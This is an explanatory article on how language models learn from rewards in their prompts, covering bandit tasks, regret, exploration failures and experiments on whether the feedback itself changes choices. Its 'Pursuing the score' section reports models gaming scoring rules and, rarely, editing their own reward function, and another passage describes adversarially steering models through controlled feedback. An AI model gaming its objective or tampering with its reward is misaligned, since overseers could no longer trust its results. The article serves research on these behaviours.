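# Steering language models' exploration and exploitation through reward feedback in the prompt

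## What does it mean for a model to learn from rewards in its prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any given text. Even if the weights then stay fixed, the model can behave differently from one request to the next because its prompt, the text it receives, can change. For example, the prompt can include the model's earlier choices and the reward each one received. If the model's choices improve as this record grows, researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

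A game about two planets, which Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, is close to the simplest case. An opening message describes the model as a space explorer who must pick Planet X or Planet Y in each round, wants as many gold coins as possible, and does not know how likely either planet is to have any. The sample prompt then lists the results of earlier trials: the explorer found 100 coins on X in trial 1, nothing on X in trial 2, and nothing on Y in trial 3. It ends with the question "Which planet do you want to go to in Trial 4?", and the model answers with a single letter.

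If the model answers X, the experimenters' program looks up whether X earns a reward on that trial, adds a fourth line to the record, and sends the whole text back with a question about trial 5. By trial 100 the record has 99 lines. Nothing else passes from one request to the next. In *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024) write this loop as P(t+1) = (P(t), C(t), F(t)), where the next prompt consists of the old prompt, what the model wrote, and the feedback.

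Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Run and Ding (2026) compare this with in-context reinforcement learning in their survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. In the ordinary case, experience produces new weights θ′ = θ − α∇L, a small step in the direction that reduces a measure of error L, and the new weights determine the next action. In the in-context case, θ stays fixed, and the action depends on the current observation and a context C that holds the history. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that with constant weights, any improvement has to come from the growing context. Memory of the training tasks does not explain all of this improvement. The same paper cites a 2023 experiment by Laskin and colleagues, in which a network improved on bandit problems where the best options were the opposite of those in its training problems.

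### The bandit task and regret

The two-planet game is a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a chooser has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the chooser picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm gives rewards at random, with fixed odds that the chooser doesn't know. Wang and colleagues used two arms and 100 rounds. In one condition, Planet X gave a reward on 75% of visits and Planet Y on 25%. In another, both gave a reward on 25%.

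An explorer sees only the reward from the arm they choose, so one who always visits X cannot find out whether Y is better. Exploration means choosing an arm to learn what reward it gives, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best from the results so far. A single trip can usually serve only one of these purposes.

Regret measures the cost of the trips that went to the wrong place:

R(T) = μ\*T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

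Here μ\* is the average payoff of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average payoff of the arm chosen in round t. A trip that finds coins counts as 1 and an empty trip as 0. If planet X pays 75% of the time and planet Y pays 25%, a hundred trips to X should yield 75 finds. An explorer who makes 20 of the hundred trips to Y should expect 80 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.25 = 65, for a regret of 10. Each trip to Y adds 0.5, even if it finds coins, because the formula uses average payoffs. An even split between the planets gives a regret of 25, and a hundred trips to Y gives 50. When both planets pay 25% of the time, regret is zero whatever the explorer does, so researchers have to describe a model's preference for one planet differently, usually as the share of trips to each.

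A simple chooser can do badly. One example is Greedy, which *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) includes in its comparisons. Greedy tries each arm once, then always takes the one with the highest average reward so far. On the 75/25 planets, the first try of X gives nothing and the first try of Y gives coins in one run in sixteen (0.25 × 0.25). X's average then stays at zero while Y's stays above zero, so Greedy never returns to X. Its regret over 100 trials in such a run is 49.5.

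Much of the later research uses two better algorithms as benchmarks. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as that arm is chosen more often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's possible average reward, draws one sample per arm, and picks the arm with the highest sample.

Given the three-trial record in the sample prompt and the settings that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, UCB scores X at 1.21 and Y at 1.00, so it goes to X. One more empty trip to X would lower its score to 0.91 and send the algorithm to Y. Thompson sampling goes to X with 70% probability and to Y with 30%. Both algorithms, unlike greedy, have a proven guarantee that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round keeps falling.

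### A rule that links rewards to choices

UCB and Thompson sampling are recipes for choosing well. To describe how a person, an animal or a language model in fact chooses, psychologists often start from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain for just this kind of task. Each option has an estimated value V, which starts at zero. After a choice that earns reward r, the value of the chosen option changes:

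V(new) = V + A(r − V)

The difference r − V is the surprise, and the learning rate A, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it goes into the new estimate. The option not chosen keeps its old value. A second formula, the softmax rule, turns values into choices. For two planets it is

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_X − V_Y)))

where β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the choice is a coin flip, and as β grows the option with the higher value wins nearly every time. (Sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more or less random, is a different quantity. An experimenter sets it in advance, and estimates β afterwards from the choices.)

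This example uses A = 0.2, β = 5 and the record from the sample prompt. The values of both options start at zero, so the chance of choosing X is 50%. On trial 1, the explorer finds coins on X, so V_X becomes 0 + 0.2(1 − 0) = 0.2 and the chance of choosing X next rises to 73%. On trial 2, X is empty, so V_X becomes 0.2 + 0.2(0 − 0.2) = 0.16 and the chance falls to 69%.

A much faster learner, with A = 0.8, has a V_X of 0.8 after the coins and a 98% chance of choosing X. After the empty trip, V_X falls to 0.8 + 0.8(0 − 0.8) = 0.16 and the chance falls to 69%, both the same as for the slow learner. We therefore cannot distinguish the two learners from the next choice alone. Estimating A takes long runs of choices, preferably many of them. On trial 3, the empty trip to Y changes nothing, because Y's value of zero already predicted an empty trip.

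Simpler rules can produce similar behavior. Wilson and Collins also describe win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a reward and changes it after a loss, and a choice kernel, which ignores rewards and favors the option chosen most often recently. On trial 4 of the sample prompt, win-stay, lose-shift picks X because Y has just lost. The choice kernel favors X because X was chosen twice recently and Y once. Rescorla-Wagner favors X because of the coins. Since all three rules favor X, a model's answer of X doesn't show which of them, if any, describes it. Even a good fit over many trials would not show that the network computes anything like V internally.

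### When a changed choice counts as learning

Run and Ding propose keeping the situation the same, swapping one valid context for another, and checking whether the choices move in the direction the new evidence supports and whether they earn more as a result. In the two-planet game, one could leave the three trips unchanged and move the coins from trial 1 to trial 3, so that Y paid and X did not. Rescorla-Wagner and win-stay, lose-shift would then favor Y, but the choice kernel would still favor X.

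Improvement alone can mislead. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies in-context reinforcement learning by performance that improves with more task information in the context. But *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found such improvement on programming problems and in a simulated science course, and flipping, randomizing or deleting the rewards hardly changed it. Most of the improvement came from having the past attempts in the prompt. Bandit tasks are less exposed to this problem, because an old program contains useful material whatever its score, while a list of visited planets without rewards gives almost no information about where the coins are. For a model with frozen weights, it is safest to use "learn" as a claim about behavior, meaning that the model's later choices change with the rewards in the record and get better.

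### Ways to steer a model

If rewards in the prompt can change a model's choices, then someone who controls the rewards may be able to steer the model deliberately. The controller sets only the reward reported after each choice, and leaves the task description, option names and weights unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, trained a program to steer four models this way in the two-planet game.

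Instructions also steer a model through the prompt, but they tell it how to behave. Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared a neutral description of a bandit task with a "suggestive" one that explicitly raised the need to balance exploration and exploitation. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, classify this kind of steering as prompt design, which controls behavior without changing the model's parameters, and distinguish it from fine-tuning, which changes them. A line reporting that Planet Y was empty contains no request, so it can affect behavior only through how the model interprets the result.

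A more invasive method changes the activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. Rahn and colleagues recorded them just before each choice in a two-button bandit, averaged them with extra weight on the moments when the choice was most uncertain, and added the resulting vector back at one layer while the model wrote its answer. This made the model, which was Mixtral-8x7B in most experiments, explore more. Raising the sampling temperature did not have this effect. Even when both buttons gave the same average reward, the model kept settling on one of them until the temperature was so high that its output no longer contained a valid choice. Temperature adds randomness to the selection of individual words, but the choice of button depends on a whole written thought and the computation behind it. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language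 models* (2026) reports that activation steering can also change how often models switch between clusters of related meanings instead of staying within one, though the strength of the effect varied by model and layer.

Training, unlike learning from rewards in the prompt, changes the model's weights. *RAGEN* (2025) uses a two-armed bandit as one of its environments for training language-model agents by reinforcement learning. Its prompt asks the model to guess from the arms' names which one gives higher rewards, so the names can influence a choice before the model receives any reward. An experiment that tests only the effect of feedback has to hold such cues constant.

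### What a preference is, and what a controller might change

A model that takes Planet X on 90 of 100 trials has a preference for X, which here means only that it tends to choose X within that context, not that it has a wish or feeling. Each run of the two-planet game starts with an empty record and the model's weights never change, so a preference learned from rewards doesn't carry over to the next run. If a system saves its record and puts it into later prompts, however, the preference can last as long as the saved text does. Models can also have preferences before they see any rewards. Those that Wang and colleagues tested almost always chose X first, so a fair measure of steering needs a comparison with choices under ordinary rewards.

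Someone who controls the feedback might want to change how much the model explores, which option it settles on, or whether it later leaves that option. Each of these can change without the others. The vector that Rahn and colleagues added makes a model try both buttons more without favoring either. A few early rewards from Y might make a model settle on Y without making it more likely to try X. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count runs in which the model permanently stops choosing the best arm separately from runs in which it keeps choosing all arms about equally, because total reward can hide both problems.

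How quickly an explorer abandons an option that has stopped giving rewards depends on how much weight it gives old evidence relative to new. Run and Ding call evidence stale when it describes a world that has since changed. Suppose an explorer values X at 0.8 and Y at 0.25, and X stops giving any reward. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, X's value falls below Y's after four unrewarded visits with a learning rate of A = 0.3, and after twelve with A = 0.1. An explorer that keeps a plain average of all its rewards from X would need 23 unrewarded visits if the 0.8 came from ten earlier visits, and 221 if it came from a hundred.

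## Does reward in the prompt really change what a model does?

After fifty rounds of feedback, a model has had fifty tries as well as fifty rewards, its prompt has grown, and it can copy or avoid its earlier answers. Its results might therefore improve even if the rewards were random numbers. Much of the evidence for in-context reinforcement learning comes from tasks in which models write programs, essays or plans, which give them far more to copy than the single letters in the two-planet game.

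### Fifty attempts at the same problem

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues argue that models do learn from the reward itself. Their first prompt contains a task and an instruction. The model answers, and a program or a second request to a model gives the answer a numerical score. Each later prompt lists all the earlier answers with their scores, labelled "Reward", followed by the same task and an instruction. The list includes failed attempts and isn't sorted by score, and the model gets no feedback except the numbers.

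The exploration instruction is to give an answer that differs at every step from all earlier ones. The exploitation instruction is to use earlier attempts to earn a higher reward. One version of the method alternates between the two instructions. In the other, every prompt describes both options and the model chooses one.

Song and colleagues compared this loop with three other ways to use many attempts. Best-of-N draws separate answers and keeps the best. Self-Refine has the model criticize its latest answer in words and revise it. After each attempt, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong, then puts those notes into the next prompt in place of the attempts and scores.

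The largest gain came in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and also scored each step, from 0 if 24 looked out of reach to 3 if it looked certain. After 50 attempts, the alternating version had solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the version that let the model pick had solved 84%. Best-of-N solved 49%, Self-Refine 47% and Reflexion 44%. Extra attempts alone can't explain the difference, because Best-of-N also had them and used the true result to select its best answer.

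In the creative writing task, GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs ending in four unrelated sentences, and it scored its own drafts from 1 to 10. A separate automated judge preferred the loop's final text to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons, to Self-Refine's in 86% and to Best-of-N's in 94%. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, itself awards up to 100 points per task. GPT-4.1 mini's best scores there averaged 88 with the alternating version, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for Best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion.

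The results in competition mathematics were more mixed. On problems from AIME, an American high-school contest, Qwen3-32B solved 23% without any of these methods, 33% with Reflexion, 43% with Self-Refine and 47% with the loop. The loop's lead over Self-Refine amounts to about one problem in thirty. On the harder HMMT contest the loop led more clearly, solving 33% to Reflexion's 23% and Self-Refine's 17%. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, the loop no longer led on either contest. Self-Refine was ahead on AIME, 83% to 80%, and Reflexion tied with the loop on HMMT at 60%.

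Another test was meant to rule out that the model was only searching through what it already knew. GPT-4.1 mini had to write abstracts for 30 papers from their titles, all published after its training data ended. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that its version recovered. The best of 1,024 separate attempts recovered 0.44, Reflexion 0.46, and the loop 0.59 after 200 rounds. This is good evidence that the model gained information from the score, though this measure also tends to rise as a text gets longer. A run with random scores would have shown how much of the rise came from information and how much from length.

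### The runs without rewards

Comparisons with Self-Refine and Reflexion change several things at once, including the form of the feedback and the instructions, so Song and colleagues also altered their own loop one part at a time. Performance fell when they set every reward to 0 and when the prompt kept only the latest three attempts. A version with only the exploration instruction and no rewards did much worse than the full method, while one with only the exploitation instruction and true rewards did about as well. The paper plots these results as curves without giving the size of each drop.

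The alternating version can't isolate the effect of feedback, because half of its prompts tell the model to try something new. If the model changes its answer in one of those rounds, it may be following the instruction rather than reacting to a low score. In the Game of 24, the success rate rose and fell as the instructions alternated.

The run with zero rewards is a better test, but a zero is still feedback. It labels even a nearly correct attempt as having earned nothing, so some of the drop may come from false information rather than the absence of true information. The drop with a short context is even harder to interpret, because deleting old attempts removes both the attempts and their rewards.

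Song and colleagues also tested whether rewards affect attention inside Qwen3-32B. They randomly labeled five earlier texts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured 2,048 attention heads, the components that set how much each part of the prompt contributes to the next word. In 597 heads, the weight on a text varied with its reward, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The heads that gave more weight to low-reward texts somewhat outnumbered those that gave more weight to high-reward texts. The reward therefore affects the network's computation, but the experiment did not measure whether it changed the answer.

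### Learning from right and wrong labels

The decision to keep failed attempts went against earlier experience. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a bandit task. In one version, the model reads a bank customer's message, for example that a transfer failed, and has to name the customer's intent. There are 77 possible labels, which the model isn't shown. It then receives a sentence of feedback on whether its label was right, but not the correct label. The record grows over 10,000 such queries.

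The plain version put every earlier query, answer and verdict into the prompt, and the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17% to 10%. Leaving out every wrong answer raised accuracy from 15% to 65%, so the wrong answers had caused the plain version to fail. Changing the sampling temperature did not fix it. Monea and colleagues, whose models gave a label straight away, suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about a mistake to learn from it.

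Even with the mistakes gone, the model needed some randomness, or it could keep reusing labels that had already worked. A high sampling temperature provided this, but accuracy sometimes collapsed suddenly before recovering. Including each earlier success in the prompt with a probability of only 10% was steadier. Every query then came with a different set of examples, which varied the answers. Llama reached 66% accuracy this way, compared with 85% when the prompt contained correct labels from people.

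Because of the filter, these gains do not by themselves show that the model responds to rewards. The program uses the verdicts to remove the failures, so the model sees only correct examples and could copy them while ignoring the word "correct". A fairer test keeps the wrong answers in and changes only the verdicts. Monea and colleagues ran this test too, using Llama 3.1 8B and randomly sampled records, on the banking task and on a set of assistant requests with 150 labels.

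| Verdicts in the record | Banking, 77 labels | Assistant requests, 150 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No record yet | 17% | 25% |
| True | 46% | 58% |
| None | 31% | 39% |
| Reversed | 28% | 45% |

Both the attempts and the rewards in the prompt helped. A record of attempts without any verdicts raised accuracy by 14 points on both tasks, close to half of the gain with true verdicts. That is not negligible, although Monea and colleagues describe the gains without true verdicts that way. True verdicts added another 15 points on the first task and 19 on the second. Each figure comes from 500 test queries and has a standard error of about two points, so these differences are too large to be sampling noise in the test.

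The attempts helped because a label like "declined transfer" is informative even without a reward. When Monea and colleagues replaced the labels with strings such as "label5", a record of attempts without rewards produced no improvement. When the record included rewards and left out wrong answers, Llama's accuracy on the 150-label task rose from about 1% to 28%.

### What followed

The models in that experiment are more than two years old. Later work used stronger models and often assumed that the reward affects what they do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that a model can maximize a numeric reward while its weights stay fixed, although it calls the reinforcement learning "apparent". *TR-ICRL* (2026) says that performance is expected to rise steadily with the amount of relevant context. A model could show this pattern while hardly using the rewards, as Kwon and colleagues found.

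In their ScienceWorld experiments with Qwen-3.5-9B, true rewards beat no rewards by only 2 points on the final score, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues' results. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 11, so a moderate effect remains possible. Song and colleagues' method beat Self-Refine by 5 points on the same benchmark, which is well inside that range.

In a second test, Kwon and colleagues gave six models a fixed record of five attempts at each programming problem and changed only the rewards. Of the 360 model-problem pairs, 147 improved with the record and its true rewards. True rewards also beat both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of these. Ties counted as no effect, so this count probably understates the effect of the rewards, but most of the help almost certainly came from the attempts.

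The clearest sign that rewards affected the model's output came from a test of copying. Kwon and colleagues checked how often a new program by Qwen-3.5-9B matched one of ten earlier programs for the same problem. The rate was 16% when the model couldn't see the earlier programs and 34% when it could see them without rewards. True rewards raised copies of the best program from 1.8% to 3.0% of answers, and a false low reward brought them down to 1.6%. Both changes are in the direction reinforcement learning would predict, but they are small. An explicit instruction to try something different also hardly reduced copying, so this model might not have followed Song and colleagues' exploration instruction well.

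Setting rewards to zero hurt performance in one ScienceWorld experiment, while leaving them out made little difference in the other. One likely reason is where the points appear. In Song and colleagues' sample prompt, each reward is beside the action that earned it, so the model can see that focusing on the water brought 66 points. Setting these rewards to zero removes information about which step worked. Kwon and colleagues gave one total for each completed episode, so removing it only hides which whole attempt went better. This explanation is untested, because the models also differed and neither group ran the other's version.

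The wording of a reward may also matter. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with four phrases ranging from "failure" to "success", flipping the phrases did lower performance. Monea and colleagues also gave their verdicts in words. Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models such as GPT-5 mini, so their results may not hold for the largest models.

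### When feedback made decisions worse

More feedback can also make a model perform worse. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steer an agent across a grid to a goal. The prompt showed the grid as text, and the model chose to turn left, turn right, move forward or stop. The three grids were a small empty one, a large empty one, and a medium one with a wall and a single gap. Each model had 100 episodes per condition, with at most 100 steps per episode. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal as Yang and colleagues added items to the prompt one at a time.

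| Prompt | Llama: 5×5 | Llama: 16×16 | Llama: 9×9, wall | Qwen: 5×5 | Qwen: 16×16 | Qwen: 9×9, wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and grid | 98 | 98 | 31 | 80 | 100 | 29 |
| + advice on reasoning | 98 | 94 | 36 | 92 | 97 | 35 |
| + last action and its effect | 96 | 64 | 22 | 0 | 82 | 0 |
| + last reward | 93 | 63 | 18 | 63 | 89 | 0 |
| + running total of rewards | 95 | 79 | 30 | 61 | 99 | 10 |
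| + summary of own strategy | 33 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 69 | 20 |

For comparison, random moves reached the goal in 44%, 11% and 6% of episodes on the three grids. A conventional reinforcement-learning program, trained separately on each grid, always succeeded.

Llama got worse as more information was added to its prompt, but the rewards caused little of the decline. On the large grid, adding a description of the last action lowered its success rate by 30 points, and adding the last reward lowered it by one more. The running total then raised it by 16 points, before the strategy summary reduced it to zero. Qwen's success rate on the small grid rose from 0% to 63% when the last reward was added. The strongest evidence against rewards comes from a separate run that added only the running total to the basic prompt, in which Llama's success rate on the large grid fell from 98% to 83%. Yang and colleagues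 think that extra text drew the models' attention away from the parts of the prompt that mattered.

This was also a poor setting for learning from rewards. In these standard grids, the reward stays at zero until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. Every prompt therefore showed a reward of 0 and a total of 0, whether the last move was good or bad. Apart from the running total and the strategy summary, the feedback covered only the latest move, so the model had no growing record of results to compare. And since the grid already showed the goal, there were no hidden rewards to discover. The experiment is evidence that uninformative feedback can distract small models, but it is much weaker evidence about how models respond to a record in which one option has earned rewards and another has not.

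### Pursuing the score

A model that does respond to feedback may raise its score in ways nobody wanted. For example, an agent that can see which of its posts drew the most readers might write increasingly offensive ones. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in-context reward hacking for cases where a deployed model causes harmful side effects while pursuing a stated or implied objective. The model's output affects the world and the results come back to the model as input, with no training involved.

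In slides on the same work, Pan and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In output refinement, the model keeps revising its output, and in policy refinement, it changes its general course of action. They report that neither prompting nor larger models solved the problem.

Later that year, McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, found related behavior in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. After repeatedly reflecting on their attempts within the prompt, these models sometimes gamed the task by meeting its literal scoring rule while defeating its purpose, even though they had not been trained on a series of tasks that rewarded this. When the researchers then trained GPT-4o mini on highly rewarded outputs from this process, it edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

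Repeated reflection gives a model more tries and more feedback, and each try is another chance to come across a rare strategy. The written reflections also contain much more than a number. We therefore can't determine how much of the gaming the score itself caused by comparing later attempts with the first. The comparison does show that a feedback loop can bring out behavior that a single prompt would not.

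### Isolating the effect of the reward

Run and Ding's test, applied to rewards, changes only the rewards in the prompt. An experimenter can do this in several ways, which test slightly different things. In the two-planet game, deleting the rewards leaves only a list of visits, which also changes the format of the prompt. Reporting zero coins everywhere keeps the format but tells the model that both planets are bad. Shuffling the rewards among the trips keeps the format and the total number of coins but breaks the link between planet and reward. Reversing which planet paid also lets the experimenter predict the direction in which the model's choices should change.

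Deleting rewards has another weakness, because a chooser's past choices still partly reveal which options were rewarded. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated choosers whose rules were known. In one task, they picked among four options with changing rewards, and in one condition they relied only on learned values, apart from some random choices. Xie trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to predict the next choice. Its average error was 0.39 with the rewards and 0.48 without them, compared with 1.39 for pure guessing. The model predicted almost as well without the rewards, even though they had driven the choices. If a model has already played 50 rounds with real rewards, deleting them from its record therefore does not remove all information about them.

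Xie also replaced the rewards in each chooser's record with those of a different chooser. This raised the error of the true rule by 2.07 but that of the Llama predictor by only 0.19. Testing a program that imitates a chooser can therefore badly underestimate how much the chooser depends on rewards. When the chooser is a language model, an experimenter can easily avoid this problem by changing the record and testing the model itself.

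Such a test could use a record that the experimenter writes, with ten trips to each planet in a fixed order. In one version, eight trips to X and two trips to Y are rewarded. The other version swaps these rewards but keeps the same visits, names and instructions. Suppose the model picks X in 70 of 100 answers to the first version and in 40 of 100 to the second. Swapping the rewards then changed how often it picks X by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43. A fixed preference for the name X would affect both versions, so it would not by itself explain the difference. To measure an effect to within 5 points, the experimenter would need up to about 770 answers per version.

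A test on a fixed record measures only the model's response to that record. In a real run, a changed reward affects the model's next choice, which determines what it sees after that, so a small initial effect can grow or fade. To measure the total effect, the experimenter has to let the model play through many fresh runs with true rewards and many with altered ones.

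## How well do models explore with only the record of past rewards?

An experimenter can write a record of past rewards that includes many tries of every option, but a model that plays for itself has to build its own record. If it never tries the best option, skill at reading the record won't help. Researchers therefore let models play whole games and check which options they try, as well as how much reward they earn.

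### The 2024 bandit experiments

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main task, a model chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward on 60% of presses and the other four on 40%. An easier version had four buttons, one of which gave a reward on 75% of presses and the others on 25%.

The 32 prompts differed in five ways. They described the options as buttons or as advertisements, and some included a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation. The history was either a list of all past rounds or a summary with each button's number of presses and average reward. The model had to name one option or give a probability for each, and it either answered at once or wrote out its reasoning first. The team ran some of the prompts at two sampling temperatures. Because GPT-4 was expensive, they tested it on only ten combinations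 of prompt and temperature in the main task, with ten games each.

Total reward is noisy over so few games, so the team also measured two kinds of failure. A game is a suffix failure if the model never chooses the best option in the second half. In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps spreading its choices evenly. The team measured this by multiplying the least-chosen option's share of rounds by the number of options, which gives 1 for a perfectly even split. The table shows some of the results on the five-button task. Reward is scaled so that always pressing a 40% button scores 0 on average and always pressing the 60% button scores 1.

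| Chooser | Median reward | Suffix failures | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, giving probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint, summary and written reasoning | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button (a suffix failure) about as often as Greedy did. Asking for probabilities removed these failures, but then the model never narrowed its choices enough. Only the combination in the last row avoided both problems. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. On the easier task, most GPT-4 prompts avoided suffix failures and behaved much like Greedy.

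In the successful version of GPT-4, a program kept the counts and averages, and the prompt told the model that exploration mattered. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then ran 40 longer games of 200 rounds with this summary and 40 with the full list of rounds, keeping the hint and the written reasoning in both. There was one suffix failure with the summary and five with the list. They conclude that the summary is important, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, and the games with the full list had the higher median reward. Later papers, including *DORA Explorer* (2026), reuse this kind of task.

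### How low regret can hide poor exploration

In the table, GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more than UCB even though half of its games ended in a suffix failure. The two-planet game shows how this can happen. Suppose an explorer always starts at X, alternates between the planets until one gives coins, and then stays there for the rest of the game.

When X has coins on 75% of trips and Y on 25%, the explorer's first trip to X finds coins in three games out of four. In those games, it makes all hundred trips to X and its regret is zero. But it learns nothing about Y, and would have made the same trips even if Y had coins every time.

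This careless explorer's regret averages 3.9 over all games, including those that end up on Y. A more careful explorer, who visits each planet ten times and then stays with the one that gave more rewards, has an average regret of 5.4, almost all of it from the ten trips to Y. The careless explorer therefore does better on regret. If we swap the planets, so that Y gives a reward on 75% of trips, the careful explorer's regret stays at 5.4, but the careless explorer's rises to about 16 because it now gets stuck on X in 31% of games.

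Like this explorer, the models that Wang and colleagues tested almost always chose X first, so low regret when X was the better planet could come from a lucky first choice. When both planets were equally likely to give a reward, the same models hardly ever switched after a loss, but they still earned about 25 rewards in 100 trials, as they would have with any strategy.

The fault is also easier to see in longer games. Greedy gets stuck on the worse planet in at least one game in sixteen, and each trip there adds 0.5 to its regret. Its average regret over T trips is therefore at least about T/32, which is 3 after 100 trips and 31 after 1,000. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the basic prompt for 500 rounds, more than 60% of the 20 games had suffix failures, and its reward was well below UCB's.

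Counting the options a model tries can also reveal too little exploration. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Qwen3-32B chose among three options whose names hinted at the best one. By turn 9 it had no regret and had tried only one option. When the names were misleading, it tried 1.7 options on average, and its regret was 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the worst.

### Buttons that models never try

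Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, counted how many options Google's Gemma 2 models (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) tried. Each model played 64 bandit tasks, each with ten buttons and 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth round because they kept returning to the best of the few they had already tried.

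With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45% of them. Yet the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds. UCB presses every button once before it compares them, which takes 20 of the 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues call the models' lead an artifact of the short game.

The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, also copied frequent choices from the record. Schmied and colleagues tested this by writing records of random choices and repeating the last choice up to 100 times. The model picked the most frequent button in up to 96% of cases, even when that button had given low rewards. The 27B model did so in only 14% of cases, but it mostly picked the button with the best rewards so far instead of exploring. The researchers suggest that the copying is left over from pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text.

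In another experiment, Gemma 2 27B had to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores. It worked out the right button 87% of the time. But in those cases it chose that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the button with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.) Schmied and colleagues call this failure to act on a correct calculation a knowing-doing gap.

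Once a model has tried every button, the best-scoring button overall is also the best-scoring tried button. Under the team's definitions, the 58% must therefore come from rounds in which the calculation gave an untried button the highest score and the model pressed one it had already tried. When the team made the models try every button at the start, the 27B model came close to UCB's regret, so it could use the results well once it had them.

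Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning reduced these problems but did not eliminate them. The 2B and 9B models generated reasoning before each choice in bandit tasks, and training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Regret fell for both models. The 2B model's coverage of the ten buttons dropped at first but was 12 points higher after 30,000 updates. When a record contained at most ten repetitions, the share of choices that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high when there were more repetitions.

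Adding a reward of one point for each untried button during training raised coverage to 70%, compared with 50% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on examples of UCB's play reduced regret to about UCB's level.

Reward training can also reduce exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured how much of a text-based world a model examined when it had no task to complete. Reinforcement learning on task completion lowered Qwen3-4B's average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. One plausible explanation for the difference is that trying buttons in a bandit task helps the model earn rewards later in the same game, while training on a stated task favors going straight to the goal.

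*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B chose the better of two slot machines 89% of the time, far ahead of UCB at 48%. Such good exploration by a small model is hard to accept, because other figures in the paper look wrong. The random chooser picked the better machine only 32% of the time, when it should have done so about half the time. The paper also credits Qwen3-4B with 11,150 rewards from 12,500 choices, but the better machine paid out on 65% of plays, so even perfect choices should have earned only about 8,125.

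### Using a full record and suggesting new options

Gemma's results suggest models are better at exploitation than exploration. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) seems to conclude the opposite, but it tested exploration in a different sense.

Their exploitation tests gave the model a complete record and asked for one choice. In the simplest version, the record listed the same number of past rewards for each of five buttons, and the right answer was the button with the highest average. GPT-5 mini always answered correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made more mistakes as the record got longer and as the best two averages got closer. Some of the failures in the 2024 experiments may therefore have come from misreading the record.

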